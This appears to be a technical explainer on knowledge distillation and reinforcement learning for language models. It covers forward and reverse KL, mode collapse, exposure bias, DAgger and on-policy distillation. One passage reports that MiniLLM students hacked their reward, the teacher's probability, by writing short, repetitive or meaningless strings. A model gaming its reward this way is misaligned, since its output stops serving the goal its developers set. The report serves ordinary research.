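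When the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, we get P by multiplying the starting probability of every correct answer by e^(1/β) and then rescaling. With the spreading student as S₀ and β = 0.5, P gives about 47% each to A and B and 5% to X. At β = 0.1, X drops to 0.002%. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, shows that as β approaches zero, P approaches the "filtered model", the starting model restricted to its correct answers. Of all distributions that give only correct answers, this is the closest to S₀ in reverse KL.

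The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) correctly describes SFT as minimising forward KL and RL as minimising reverse KL. The targets also differ, since supervised distillation trains the student to match the teacher, while RL with a KL penalty trains it to match its own starting distribution, reweighted by reward.

### How reward can narrow a student

In the A/B/X example, RL with a small penalty can reduce variety even though the filtered model uses A and B equally, because the small student cannot represent the filtered model. Suppose training starts from the spreading student and can either stay there or move to the committed one. Staying gives J = 0.70. Committing gives J = 0.99 − 0.94β, because the KL between the two students is 0.94. The committed student therefore has the higher J whenever β is below about 0.31. Lowering β moves the target towards an even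 split between A and B, but below that threshold the better of the two students almost never uses one of them.

Dymetman argues that this happens generally when a student cannot represent the filtered model. In one toy example, two policies choose among five outputs, three of them correct. The first policy is right 93% of the time and keeps nearly the same mix of correct outputs as the filtered model. The second is right 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on a single output. The objective favours the second policy when β is small enough.

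The lost variety matters if someone can check several attempts. Suppose method A fails on a new problem, B works, and neither student can tell in advance. The committed student has a 15% chance of using B at least once in sixteen attempts, compared with 99.9% for the spreading student. Researchers measure success over repeated attempts with *pass@k*, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. As Dymetman notes, several studies have found that RLVR raises accuracy on single attempts but lowers pass@k for large k, sometimes below the starting model's.

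A student with unlimited capacity could lose variety too. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, find two causes in the target P itself. First, differences in reward have an exponential effect. At β = 0.001, a reward advantage of 0.01 multiplies a response's probability relative to another's by about 22,000. Second, when two responses earn the same reward, P keeps their original ratio. If the starting model writes A 99 times as often as B, A remains 99 times as likely under P, however small β is. Their remedy raises the reward of correct answers that the starting model seldom writes, until P gives every good answer the same probability.

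They also warn that reversing the KL in the penalty does not make training cover more answers, because it also changes the target. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) tested this in one setting and found that a reverse-KL penalty worked better for mathematics than a forward one. According to the paper, this is probably because the forward penalty kept the model's output too random.

Korbak and colleagues point out that without any penalty, the optimum puts all its probability on the highest-scoring texts, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. When several texts tie for the highest score, there are many optima, some with plenty of variety, but training doesn't necessarily find the varied ones. In the arithmetic example with three possible responses, training more strongly reinforced the correct solution that the student already wrote more often. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level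 Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* attributes the narrowing to maximising average reward itself, and proposes scaling by inverse probability as a correction. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) instead approximates forward KL to a reward-based target within each group of attempts, because sampling directly from such a target is intractable.

### Why unlikely tokens count for so much in SFT

SFT already has a form of inverse-probability scaling built in. Write ∇ for the gradient, the direction in which a change of parameters increases a quantity fastest. The *policy gradient*, which RL follows, is the gradient of average reward:

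∇Eₛ[r(y)] = Eₛ[r(y) × ∇log S(y)]

SFT follows ∇log S(y*), where y* is the target text. This can also be written as an average over the student's own samples:

∇log S(y*) = Eₛ[(1{y = y*}/S(y)) × ∇log S(y)]

1{y = y*} equals 1 when the student writes exactly the target and 0 otherwise, so only the target's term in the average is nonzero. The fraction takes the place of the reward and gives an exact copy the weight 1/S(y*), as in the implied reward that Jiang and colleagues describe.

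SFT takes the target token from the training data, so the student doesn't have to write it first. If the student gives that token a probability of p, SFT pushes up its logit by 1 − p, whereas a reward of 1 for writing it would push the logit up by p × (1 − p) on average. SFT's push is therefore the average reward push multiplied by a weight of 1/p. In *On the Generalization of SFT*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) blame this weight for SFT's weak generalisation, arguing that it produces excessively large gradients when the target is unlikely. Although the weight has no upper limit, SFT's push on the token's logit never exceeds 1.

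| Student's probability for the target token | Push from SFT | Average push from a reward of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

The two columns are nearly equal for likely tokens but differ by a factor of 1,000 for a token with probability 0.001. SFT pushes hardest on the tokens that are least likely under the student. Such a token might be the key step of a method the student lacks, but it might also be a typo or the teacher's usual way of starting a sentence.

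Wu, Zhou and colleagues multiply each token's loss by p, which turns the middle column into the last one. They call this fix "reward rectification". They fine-tuned five models on 100,000 worked mathematics solutions and tested them on five benchmarks. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

| Student | Before training | SFT | Reweighted SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 1.19 | 3.24 | 4.65 |
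| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 1.00 | 6.33 | 11.02 |
| DeepSeekMath, 7 billion | 2.64 | 9.82 | 18.15 |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5 billion | 15.92 | 18.01 | 31.58 |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 7 billion | 21.25 | 23.62 | 37.15 |

The smallest Qwen model averaged 35.43 when trained on its own correct answers with reweighting, compared with 23.97 for ordinary SFT on such answers and 32.00 for RL with four attempts per question.

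These gains are large, but they only partly support the theory behind the fix. The derivation is about the probability of a whole response, so cancelling the weight exactly would mean multiplying the loss by that probability. When Wu, Zhou and colleagues tried this on the smallest Qwen model, it scored 15.75, slightly below its score before training, because whole-response probabilities are so small that almost no training signal remains. Reducing the influence of unlikely tokens individually worked instead. The tests also sampled tokens from the model's full probability distribution, so some of the gain may come from students making fewer random slips, as the committed student does.

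Unlikely tokens also tend to carry new information. On a set of factual questions, ordinary SFT raised accuracy from 31.24% to 36.62%, while the reweighted version lowered it to 30.14%. *Beyond Log Likelihood* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern across a wider range of tasks. As a rough measure of what a model already knows, it used the average probability the model gives to the training text before fine-tuning. For mathematics this was about 0.8, and down-weighting unlikely tokens helped a great deal. Ignoring every token with a probability below 0.2 raised the larger Qwen mathematics model's score from 22.67 to 38.16. For medical reasoning, at about 0.5, down-weighting made little difference. For puzzles with text drawn in unusual lettering, at about 0.01, ordinary SFT was better.

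Another correction inspired by RL reweights whole questions. *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) points out that SFT has no baseline, so it gives every example equal weight however well the student already does on the question. The method subtracts the student's current success rate, which gives more weight to questions the student usually gets wrong. Reward rectification, by contrast, gives less weight to hard tokens.

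### Does the contrast hold for language models?

Distillation researchers adopted reverse KL to keep students from spreading probability too widely. *MiniLLM* (Gu, Dong and colleagues, 2024; first released in 2023) was an influential early example. It illustrated the problem by fitting a single bell curve to a distribution with several peaks, or *modes*. Forward KL stretched the curve across the peaks and the gaps between them (mode-covering), while reverse KL fitted it to the largest peak (mode-seeking). The paper's students did better with reverse KL than with ordinary distillation, mainly when the expected reply was longer than five tokens.

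The method needed several stabilisers. Without them, the students hacked the reward, which was the teacher's probability, by learning to write short, repetitive or meaningless strings that the teacher assigned high probability.

Wu, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models*, object that a language model isn't restricted to a bell curve, because its softmax can give the tokens any set of probabilities, with as many peaks as necessary. They prove that, for a single token, the gradients of forward and reverse KL are each zero only when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. Their toy models reached the same result with either direction after about 200 passes through the data. Early in training, forward KL fitted the teacher's likely tokens first, while reverse KL started with the unlikely ones.

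The experiments with real models were much shorter, at 10 or 20 passes, and showed small and inconsistent differences between forward and reverse KL. With a 120-million-parameter student, forward KL scored higher on one test of similarity to reference answers (23.46 to 22.62), while reverse KL scored higher on another (17.88 to 16.63). A mixture that gave more weight to whichever direction addressed the larger current error beat both on all three tests.

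Luong, Tran and Chen (2026), in *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation*, reply that the shared optimum assumes the student has enough capacity and is trained to completion. In their toy experiment, forward and reverse KL ended up close together with a vocabulary of 1,000 tokens. With 50,000 tokens, a more realistic size, reverse KL converged much faster.

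The reply seems right about small students. A softmax can produce any probabilities for a single context, but a student uses the same parameters in every context, and those parameters may not be able to produce the right probabilities in all of them. The student in the A/B/X example has this limit. The objection still shows that the bell-curve picture is a poor guide when a student is large enough to match its teacher.

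Luong and colleagues also found a drawback to reverse KL. Their reverse-KL students had an average confidence of 0.91, compared with 0.75 for forward KL, and were more confident than the teacher. The share of distinct two-word sequences in their output fell from 0.755 to 0.600, although a second measure of diversity hardly changed. To explain this, they split reverse KL at each token into two parts. The first is the mismatch on the target token, to which the student gives probability q, and the second is the mismatch among all other tokens, multiplied by 1 − q. Raising q from 0.75 to 0.91 cuts the weight on the second part from 0.25 to 0.09, so the student can lower its loss by becoming more confident without learning anything about the alternatives. Replacing 1 − q with a constant prevents this, and in their tests it improved both accuracy and diversity.

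The choice of test may also affect which direction of KL performs better. Busbridge and colleagues recommend forward KL because their 546-million-parameter student predicted ordinary text better with it (a loss of 2.42, against 2.70 with reverse KL). But that loss is averaged over given text, so it penalises a student for what it fails to cover, as forward KL does, and does not measure how often the student writes something wrong.

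### Moving towards a better teacher can lower reward

A student may get worse during training even if it could eventually match its teacher. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad, 2026) studies a student that learns from a better-informed copy of itself, for example one that has seen error messages from the student's failed code. In one example from the paper, there are three possible responses, and the teacher earns more reward on average than the student. The last two columns show the initial change in each probability per unit of step size.

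| Response | Reward | Student | Teacher | Change with reverse KL | Change with forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 1 | 0.05 | 0.30 | +0.128 | +0.25 |
| Mediocre | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.05 | −0.643 | −0.40 |
| Bad | 0 | 0.50 | 0.65 | +0.515 | +0.15 |
| Average reward | | 0.275 | 0.325 | −0.194 | +0.05 |

The student writes the mediocre response nine times as often as the teacher, so reverse KL sharply lowers that response's probability. Most of the freed probability goes to the bad response, and the average reward falls. Forward KL changes each response's probability in proportion to the gap between teacher and student. It also makes the bad response more likely, but it raises the probability of the excellent response enough that the average reward rises.

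Agrawal and colleagues' method, DistIL, builds on the imitation-learning algorithm DAgger. In DAgger, the learner acts and an expert shows what to do in the situations the learner reaches. DistIL minimises forward cross-entropy, the same loss as in supervised distillation, at each point in the student's own attempts. Agrawal and colleagues prove that a small enough step raises average reward whenever the teacher is better on average. The proof assumes that the student can move directly towards the teacher and that the contexts it visits stay fixed during the step. They stress that the result concerns the direction of the first step, not whether the loss covers or seeks modes.

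The guarantee also depends on using the *natural gradient*, which adjusts each step for how strongly the parameters affect the probabilities. With plain gradient steps on the logits, as in the earlier arithmetic example, forward cross-entropy would also lower the average reward, at an initial rate of 0.05 per unit of step size. The excellent response starts with a probability of only 0.05, so raising its logit adds little probability at first. At either objective's optimum in this example, the student matches the teacher and earns an average reward of 0.325.

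In practice, DistIL uses a standard RL procedure that limits the size of each update. After five hours of training on science questions, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen student averaged 76.1% with DistIL and 73.0% with an existing reverse-KL method. Unlike that method, DistIL also assigns credit to early tokens based on the disagreements with the teacher that they lead to later. A version of DistIL without this feature did worse in a materials science test, so the direction of KL alone does not explain the gain.

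## Errors in situations the teacher never reaches

A student can match its teacher closely on the teacher's own texts and still do badly when it works alone. Suppose a teacher's algebra solutions run to forty lines and contain no slips, but the student drops a minus sign in line 3 of its own solution. From line 4 on, it is continuing a text that contains an error, which its training data never did. Supervised distillation computes its loss only on the teacher's texts, so training does not directly control what the student does next. The student ought to notice the slip and go back, but every example has trained it to write line 4 as though lines 1 to 3 were right. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) states that the model "never learns to recover from failure".

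Exposure bias can hurt the student's performance even without an outright mistake. According to *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation* (2026), small differences in style between student and teacher can add up over a long chain of reasoning until the student reaches contexts it never saw in training.

### How errors add up over a long task

The classical analysis comes from robotics and game playing. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate a bound from an earlier paper by Ross and Bagnell. A task has N steps, and each step costs between 0 and 1. In the situations the teacher visits, the student chooses a different action from the teacher's with average probability ε. Then:

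Student's total cost ≤ teacher's total cost + N²ε

The literature usually writes this bound as T²ε, but T stands for the teacher here. One factor of N comes from the number of chances to make a first mistake, and the other from the number of later steps that the mistake can spoil. With N = 1,000 and ε = 0.0001, the bound allows an average of 100 extra wrong steps per attempt. The student has a 9.5% chance of making at least one mistake. If a student that goes wrong stays wrong to the end, it averages about 48 wrong steps per attempt, so the bound is only about twice what can really happen.

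Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), the algorithm on which DistIL builds. It works in rounds:

1. Train the student on the teacher's own runs.
2. Let the student act, and record the situations it reaches.
3. Ask the teacher what it would do in each of them.
4. Add the answers to the data, retrain on all of it, and go back to step 2.

The analysis now measures ε in the situations that the student itself visits, which gives a different bound:

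Student's total cost ≤ teacher's total cost + uNε

Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over right after it. With the same N and ε, the extra cost is at most 0.1 × u. If the teacher can recover within a few steps, u is small. If one mistake ruins the rest of the task, u can be as large as 1,000, and the bound is 100 again. DAgger finds a student that meets this bound, up to an added constant, after a number of rounds roughly proportional to uN.

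Comparing 100 with 0.1 somewhat overstates DAgger's advantage, because ε is a different quantity in each bound. Agreeing with the teacher 99.99% of the time may be much harder in the odd situations a student creates than in the teacher's orderly ones. The bound for copying also makes no assumption about whether recovery from a mistake is possible. DAgger needs a teacher who is available throughout training and a student that can fit all the collected answers at once. Its proof also requires a bowl-shaped ("strongly convex") loss, which neural networks generally don't have.

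For u to be small, the teacher must also know what to do after the student makes a mistake, and a language model may not. *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) had teachers take over students' wrong attempts at different points. The later the teachers took over, the less often they reached the right answer. On-policy distillation applies DAgger's idea to language models, so it has the same difficulty.

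Both bounds also add up losses over every step, which suits driving a car better than solving a problem. If only the final answer counts, an attempt can lose at most 1, however many of its steps are wrong. The bound for plain copying then shrinks from N²ε to Nε. In the example that is 0.1, or ten percentage points of accuracy.

### When copying does not get worse with length

The bound for copying takes ε as given. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, ask instead how much a student falls short after training on a given number of demonstrations. ("Behavior cloning" is the name for plain copying in imitation learning.) They assume that the student minimises the average of −log S(y|x), as SFT does. For a teacher that always acts the same way in the same situation, they prove:

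Teacher's reward − student's reward ≤ 8R × log(2C/δ) / m

R is the largest total reward an attempt can earn, C is the number of policies the student could end up with, m is the number of demonstrations, and δ is the small probability that the bound fails. The number of steps does not appear in the bound, so with a million possible policies, 10,000 demonstrations, δ = 0.01 and R = 1, the student loses at most 0.015 whether a solution has ten steps or ten thousand.

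The proof compares whole attempts. Until their first disagreement, student and teacher are in the same situations, so the chance that they ever disagree is the same whichever of them is acting. Minimising the log loss controls this chance directly, because the losses on the individual tokens add up to the loss on the whole attempt. Whatever the student does after the first disagreement can reduce its reward by at most R.

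This is consistent with the older bound, because longer demonstrations contain more information and so reduce the error per step. If the chance of any disagreement over a whole solution stays at 10%, the error per step is about 0.01 for a ten-step solution and 0.0001 for a thousand-step one. When each step can earn a reward of 1, R equals N, and the shortfall grows in proportion to N rather than N².

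When the teacher's behavior varies, as a language model's does because it samples its tokens, the shortfall shrinks more slowly, roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of demonstrations. It still doesn't depend on length if R is fixed. Foster and colleagues also show that, under their conditions, no method that lets the student query the teacher can do better for every set of possible policies.

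Real students often meet only some of these conditions. R stays at 1 when an answer checker gives the reward. A language model uses the same parameters at every position, so longer texts alone do not enlarge the set of policies it can learn. But the theorem also assumes that training finds the best-fitting policy and that the student can represent the teacher's policy. Training often stops well before it finds the best fit, and small students often cannot represent the teacher's policy.

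Foster and colleagues trained students to copy a simulated walking figure and an Atari player, and the students' shortfall against the teacher did not grow with the length of the task. It did grow in a third task, where the model had to close a series of open brackets in the right order. The researchers attribute this to the teacher, which has to be more complex to handle longer sequences.

The follow-up paper, *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, gives distilling a powerful teacher into a weaker student as a case where the condition can fail. The gap between the teacher and the student that SFT finds can then grow in proportion to N. If the best available student is at a squared distance of 0.0001 from the teacher and N = 1,000, the student that SFT finds can be at a squared distance on the order of 0.1. In the worst case, SFT learns nothing useful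 even though a good student is available. No objective that adds up a loss for each token, including those used by DAgger and its relatives, can guarantee slower growth. Asking the teacher about the situations the student reaches therefore does not always make up for the student's lack of capacity.

DAgger can still help in particular cases. Foster and colleagues construct a two-step task in which the teacher's first action follows a very complicated pattern, but any mistake is easy to correct at the second step. A student that only copies the teacher has to learn that pattern, while a student trained with DAgger can get the first step wrong and learn the correction.

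### Learning to retreat from a dead end

A student may also be unable to copy its teacher because the teacher has information the student lacks. Wei and Kim (2026), in *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models*, analyse such a case, where reasoning is a search for a path through a graph. From the starting point, one edge leads to a fork with W branches. Each branch is a chain of K "diamonds" that ends in a leaf, and one leaf is the target. A diamond is a pair of nodes joined by L parallel edges, and a single edge connects each diamond to the next.

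The student chooses its next edge based only on the edge it just crossed and the direction in which it crossed it, not on which leaf is the target. Before post-training, it is equally likely to choose any edge at its current node, including those that lead back.

Suppose L = 5 and the student is returning to the fork from a wrong leaf. At the first node of each diamond, five edges continue the retreat and one leads back towards the leaf, so the student keeps retreating with probability 5/6. At the second node, one edge continues the retreat and five lead back across the diamond, so the probability is 1/6. The student's chance of getting past a diamond without turning round is therefore 5/36.

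The SFT examples are shortest paths, which take the correct branch at once and never turn back. SFT changes the student's behavior in a situation at a rate proportional to how often that situation occurs in the examples. The examples contain no retreats, so the probabilities of 5/6 and 1/6 don't change. But SFT does teach the student to always continue forward once it is facing forward. If it turns around anywhere during a retreat, it now goes all the way back to the dead end and has to start again.

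In RLVR, the student earns 1 for reaching the target, minus a penalty proportional to the length of its path. Each rollout continues until it reaches the target, so rewards differ only in the penalty. Turning round during a retreat makes the path longer, so training makes it less likely. Early in training, the student may learn the wrong move for when it faces backward in the middle of a branch. It might be leaving a dead end, in which case it should keep going back, or it might have turned round on its way to the target, in which case it should turn again. The second case disappears as the student learns to keep going forward. Eventually, it goes straight to the leaf and, if the leaf is wrong, straight back.

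Wei and Kim prove that the average search time grows as W × Lᴷ after SFT and as W × K after RLVR. For W = 3, K = 5 and L = 5, that is 9,375 against 15, ignoring constants. The exact averages, worked out from the transition probabilities, are further apart:

| Student | Steps to return from a wrong leaf to the fork | Steps to find the target |
|---|---|---|
| Before post-training | 217 | about 1,090 |
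| After SFT on shortest paths | about 82,000 | about 165,000 |
| After RLVR | 11 | about 55 |

SFT on perfect solutions makes the student about 150 times slower. The original model wandered, but a wrong turn added only a few steps to its search. Software that stops the student from crossing any edge twice in the same direction removes most of the slowdown. With that software, the search time after SFT grows as W × K × L, which is 75 here, again ignoring constants.

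Copying can also succeed on this graph. Wei and Kim prove in Theorem 5 that if the original model is trained with SFT on paths from the RLVR-trained student, including dead ends and retreats, its search time grows as W × K, just as it does after RLVR. Only the training examples have changed, so the earlier failure comes from the shortest paths' lack of dead ends and retreats. Those paths come from a teacher that knows where the target is, and the student cannot copy its choice at the fork. The RLVR-trained model has to search too, so the student can represent everything it does, as Foster and colleagues' theorem requires.

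Examples of good searching still have to come from somewhere, and here they came from RL. A developer who cut the dead ends out of them would be left with the shortest paths again.

The size of the gap depends on Wei and Kim's student having separate parameters for each situation, so that examples of going forward cannot affect how it retreats. A language model uses the same parameters everywhere, so training on clean solutions could make its recovery from errors better or worse. It has probably also been trained on many texts in which people correct themselves. Wei and Kim's experiment simulates RLVR on a larger version of the graph, with 15 branches of 15 diamonds, and confirms the predicted search time of 900 steps, but it doesn't test how shared parameters or examples of self-correction would affect the gap.

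### How well distilled students recover

The students that DeepSeek distilled from R1 are closer to the case in Theorem 5, because they learned from long reasoning that includes doubts and changes of approach. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested several of these students alongside other reasoning models in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* The researchers took problems that every model had solved, interrupted each model's own reasoning at various points, and inserted a wrong step, a false fact or irrelevant text. Each model then continued eight times from each interruption. In most cases the models recovered almost perfectly, though early interruptions did more harm and the smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, did worst.

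Unfamiliar text does not seem to have been that student's main problem. In another test, models continued each other's interrupted reasoning. The small student recovered on 65% of problems when it continued its own reasoning and on 67% when it continued that of QwQ-32B, a much larger model. QwQ-32B recovered on 97% when it continued the small student's reasoning.

Expressions of doubt such as "wait" became more common right after an interruption. When von Recum and colleagues had another model paraphrase the reasoning without changing its content, the share of sentences expressing doubt fell from 15% to about 7%. Paraphrasing lowered accuracy more consistently than any other change they tried. They did not train on paraphrased reasoning, but the result is a reason to be careful about rewording a teacher's texts before training a student on them.

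Models recover much less often when the error is harder to spot. Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, gave models a nearly complete solution to a competition problem as their own first step and let them continue. With a correct solution, the 7-billion-parameter R1 student gave the right final answer 94.8% of the time. When the researchers changed the answer in the solution by 1 or 10, its accuracy fell to 28.5%. Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 71.4% to 37.0%. These errors were harder to spot than many of von Recum and colleagues' insertions, which were obviously out of place, because the reasoning before the wrong number was sound.

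Imitating a stronger teacher can also make a student's medical reasoning less accurate. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) checked individual reasoning steps before and after this training. The error rate rose from 31.1% to 61.8% in steps that proposed or weighed a diagnosis, and by 16 to 20 percentage points in other kinds of steps, including those meant to correct an earlier claim. The student could still reach the right answer, sometimes because later steps made up for an error and sometimes because the error concerned an option that didn't matter.

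None of these studies trains the same student both ways, so they provide little evidence about whether reward would have taught recovery better. Results from the nearest comparisons are mixed. von Recum and colleagues also asked models to find the first wrong step in a piece of reasoning. On logical deduction, the 32-billion-parameter R1 student found it 31.4% of the time, while QwQ, a model of the same size that its developers trained with RL, found it 66.9% of the time. On multistep arithmetic the two were almost level, at 89.4% and 90.3%. This test did not measure whether models could recover from an error, however, and *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) reports that models accurately identified unhelpful thoughts when asked to, yet struggled to recover when the same thoughts appeared in their own reasoning.

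Liao and colleagues also built a test from 53 problems, each with a wrong first step from which two smaller R1 students had failed to recover. The wrong step lowered the 32-billion-parameter R1 student's accuracy by 3.7 percentage points. Two models that other developers had trained further from that student dropped by 9.4 and 9.5 points, although they were much more accurate than it was without the wrong step. The difference is about three problems, but it suggests that training can raise accuracy without improving recovery.

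*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gives stronger evidence that a model's own errors lead to more errors. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model has a list of words with a number for each, and at every turn it receives one word and adds that word's number to a running total. The researchers altered the record of the model's earlier answers to contain a chosen share of errors. The more errors the record contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Models with more than 200 billion parameters handled a long, correct record well, but errors in the record still made them less accurate. The classical bounds use an average error rate, whereas in this experiment the rate rose as errors built up.

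Qwen3 models that had learned through RL to reason before answering did not show this effect, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that RL may have made the models aim for success instead of the most likely continuation. They also suggest that the record may have influenced the models less because it left out their earlier reasoning, so they approached each turn afresh. They found that deleting earlier turns also reduced the problem in models that answer without reasoning first, so at least part of the benefit may come from what the model sees rather than how it was trained.

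## Teacher feedback on the student's own attempts

On-policy distillation, like DAgger, trains the student in the situations its own mistakes create, but the target is still the teacher's behaviour. It should therefore remove most of SFT's shortfall if the main cause is that the student never learns from its own text, but not if the cause is having the teacher as the target.

Two early methods that gave teacher feedback on the student's own attempts were Gu and colleagues' MiniLLM and Generalized Knowledge Distillation (GKD), which Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues introduced in 2023. *Do As I Do, Not As I Say* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in its developers' experiments, GKD did better with a twentieth of the training set than supervised distillation did with all of it.

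### How the scoring works

Thinking Machines describe the algorithm in four steps:

1. The student writes an attempt at a problem, and the software records the probability S that the student gave to each token.
2. The teacher reads the attempt and computes the probability T that it would have given to each of the same tokens. It writes nothing itself, so one pass over the text is enough.
3. Each token gets the score log T − log S.
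4. An RL update uses these scores as advantages, making tokens with high scores more likely and tokens with low scores less likely. The student then makes new attempts.

The score's average over the student's samples is the negative of the reverse KL at that position, so raising that average brings the student closer to the teacher. A developer whose RL software already penalises KL from the starting model only has to measure the penalty from the teacher instead and remove the reward.

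The earlier arithmetic question, "What is 5 + 2 × 3?", shows the effect. The table again treats each response as a single choice.

| Response | Teacher | Student | Score | Average push on the logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 3 = 6, 5 + 6 = 11 | 0.90 | 0.10 | +2.20 | +0.42 |
| 5 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 11 | 0.05 | 0.15 | −1.10 | +0.13 |
| 5 + 2 = 7, 7 × 3 = 21 | 0.05 | 0.75 | −2.71 | −0.55 |

The push on each response is the student's probability of writing it times the difference between its score and the student's average score of −1.98. The middle response gains probability at first because its score is above average, even though the teacher writes it less often than the student does. If training succeeds completely, the middle response's probability falls to 0.05 and the student is right 95% of the time, the same as after supervised distillation.

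In a real attempt, the teacher's scores can also show where the reasoning went wrong. Thinking Machines gives the example of a question about ice cubes in a frying pan, where the right answer is zero because the ice melts, but the student treated it as an arithmetic problem. The teacher gave the largest penalties to the tokens that began the mistaken lines of reasoning, and none to the wrong final answer, because it was predictable from the preceding text.

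### Cost compared with RL and with more copying

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* directly compares on-policy distillation with RL. Qwen's developers applied each separately to the same 8-billion-parameter student, which had already been through supervised distillation.

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2024, pass@64 | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised distillation | 55.0 | 90.0 | Not reported |
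| Followed by RL | 67.6 | 90.0 | 17,920 |
| Followed by on-policy distillation | 74.4 | 93.3 | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation also beat RL on the other five benchmarks, with a tenth of the compute. The 3.3-point rise in pass@64 amounts to only one of the competition's 30 problems. Both methods trained the student on its own text, so the difference in results comes from the feedback and the target. The comparison also depends on having a stronger teacher, which someone has to pay to train.

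In October 2025, Thinking Machines tried to reproduce the result. Their student, Qwen3-8B-Base, scored 60% on AIME 2024 after SFT on 400,000 problems with solutions by QwQ-32B. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation raised this to 70%, using some 77,000 problems with four attempts at each. They extended the trend line for SFT and estimated that SFT alone would have needed about 2 million problems to reach 70%. By that estimate, on-policy distillation took 9 times less computation than further SFT if the teacher's solutions already existed, and about 30 times less if the teacher still had to generate them.

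Nobody carried out the 2-million-problem run, so these factors depend on the trend continuing. It could stall, although Thinking Machines point to an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek student that reached 86% by supervised distillation. The teacher in their on-policy runs was Qwen3-8B, which worked slightly better than the 32-billion-parameter model they used for the compute estimate. This teacher is the same size as the student, so the experiment does not test a student too small to match its teacher.

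Thinking Machines also trained Qwen3-8B-Base with RL for 70 steps, then used the trained model to teach a fresh copy of the original. The copy reached the teacher's score in under ten steps, with 50 to 100 times less computation. Thinking Machines suggest that most of the computation in RL goes into searching for strategies, and that a student can learn a strategy quickly once RL has found it. They also trained a student on 5,120 attempts at a single calculus problem, and it came close to its teacher's score on AIME 2024.

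### Restoring a skill after learning new facts

A company may want a model to learn its internal documents without forgetting how to follow instructions. Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B on their own documents, in one case mixed with general chat responses from the original model. They then ran on-policy distillation on general chat prompts, with the original model as the teacher.

| Model | Questions about the documents | Following instructions |
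|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 18% | 85% |
| After SFT on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| After SFT on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The same, then on-policy distillation | 41% | 83% |

The last step restored most of the lost skill without reducing the model's knowledge of the documents. Having a teacher as the target was an advantage in this case because the developers knew which behaviour they wanted to restore and already had a model that showed it.

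SFT can damage a model's instruction-following even when the training texts come from the model itself. When Thinking Machines fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on its own sampled responses, the model got worse at following instructions at every learning rate large enough to be useful. At the start, SFT's average update on such data is zero, but any one batch over-represents some responses and under-represents others, so the model's weights change. The fixed texts are then slightly off-policy, and the error can grow. On-policy distillation avoids this because a student identical to its teacher gets a score of exactly zero on every token, whatever it writes.

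### Whose text, and which direction of KL

On-policy distillation usually differs from SFT in two ways: the student writes the training text, and training minimises reverse KL instead of forward KL. Piskorz and colleagues varied these separately in their September 2026 study. Their main student had 1 billion parameters and its teachers 8 billion, and the tasks were medical questions, science questions and arithmetic puzzles.

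The direction of KL mattered more than the source of the text. Forward KL gave an average accuracy of 71–73% in every combination of text source and learning rate, while reverse KL gave between 35% and 72%. On the arithmetic puzzles with a low learning rate, reverse KL did well on text that the student was likely to write and badly on text that suited the teacher, while forward KL stayed above 80% on both.

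The difference comes from the updates. Forward KL's push on a token's logit is T − S, which is always between −1 and 1. Reverse KL's push, as in the arithmetic example, is S times the difference between the token's score and the student's average score. The reverse KL push is almost zero for a token the student hardly ever writes, even if the teacher gives it a much higher probability, but it can become very large for a token that the student often writes and the teacher gives almost no probability.

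Training on the student's own text did help on harder puzzles, which had four numbers to combine instead of three. Accuracy on these was 10 to 15% higher than with the teacher's text, under both directions of KL. But after 300 steps of subsequent RLVR, the best results came from students that had trained on the teacher's text and could solve almost none of the harder puzzles when RL began.

These tasks need short answers, with teacher responses averaging 94 to 135 tokens, so an early mistake can affect only a few later tokens. In a test with solutions averaging 622 tokens, training on the student's own text with reverse KL gave the best score, but Piskorz and colleagues ran each setting only once.

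The source of the text seems to matter much more when the student acts over many turns. In *Step-Level On-Policy Distillation*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks in which each action changes what the student sees next. They argue that scoring single tokens gives only fragments of a correction, because after the teacher marks one token as wrong, it still has to score the next one as a continuation of the uncorrected text. In their method, the student finishes its run, and the teacher then writes one complete step from each point the student reached. The student trains on these steps with the ordinary SFT loss.

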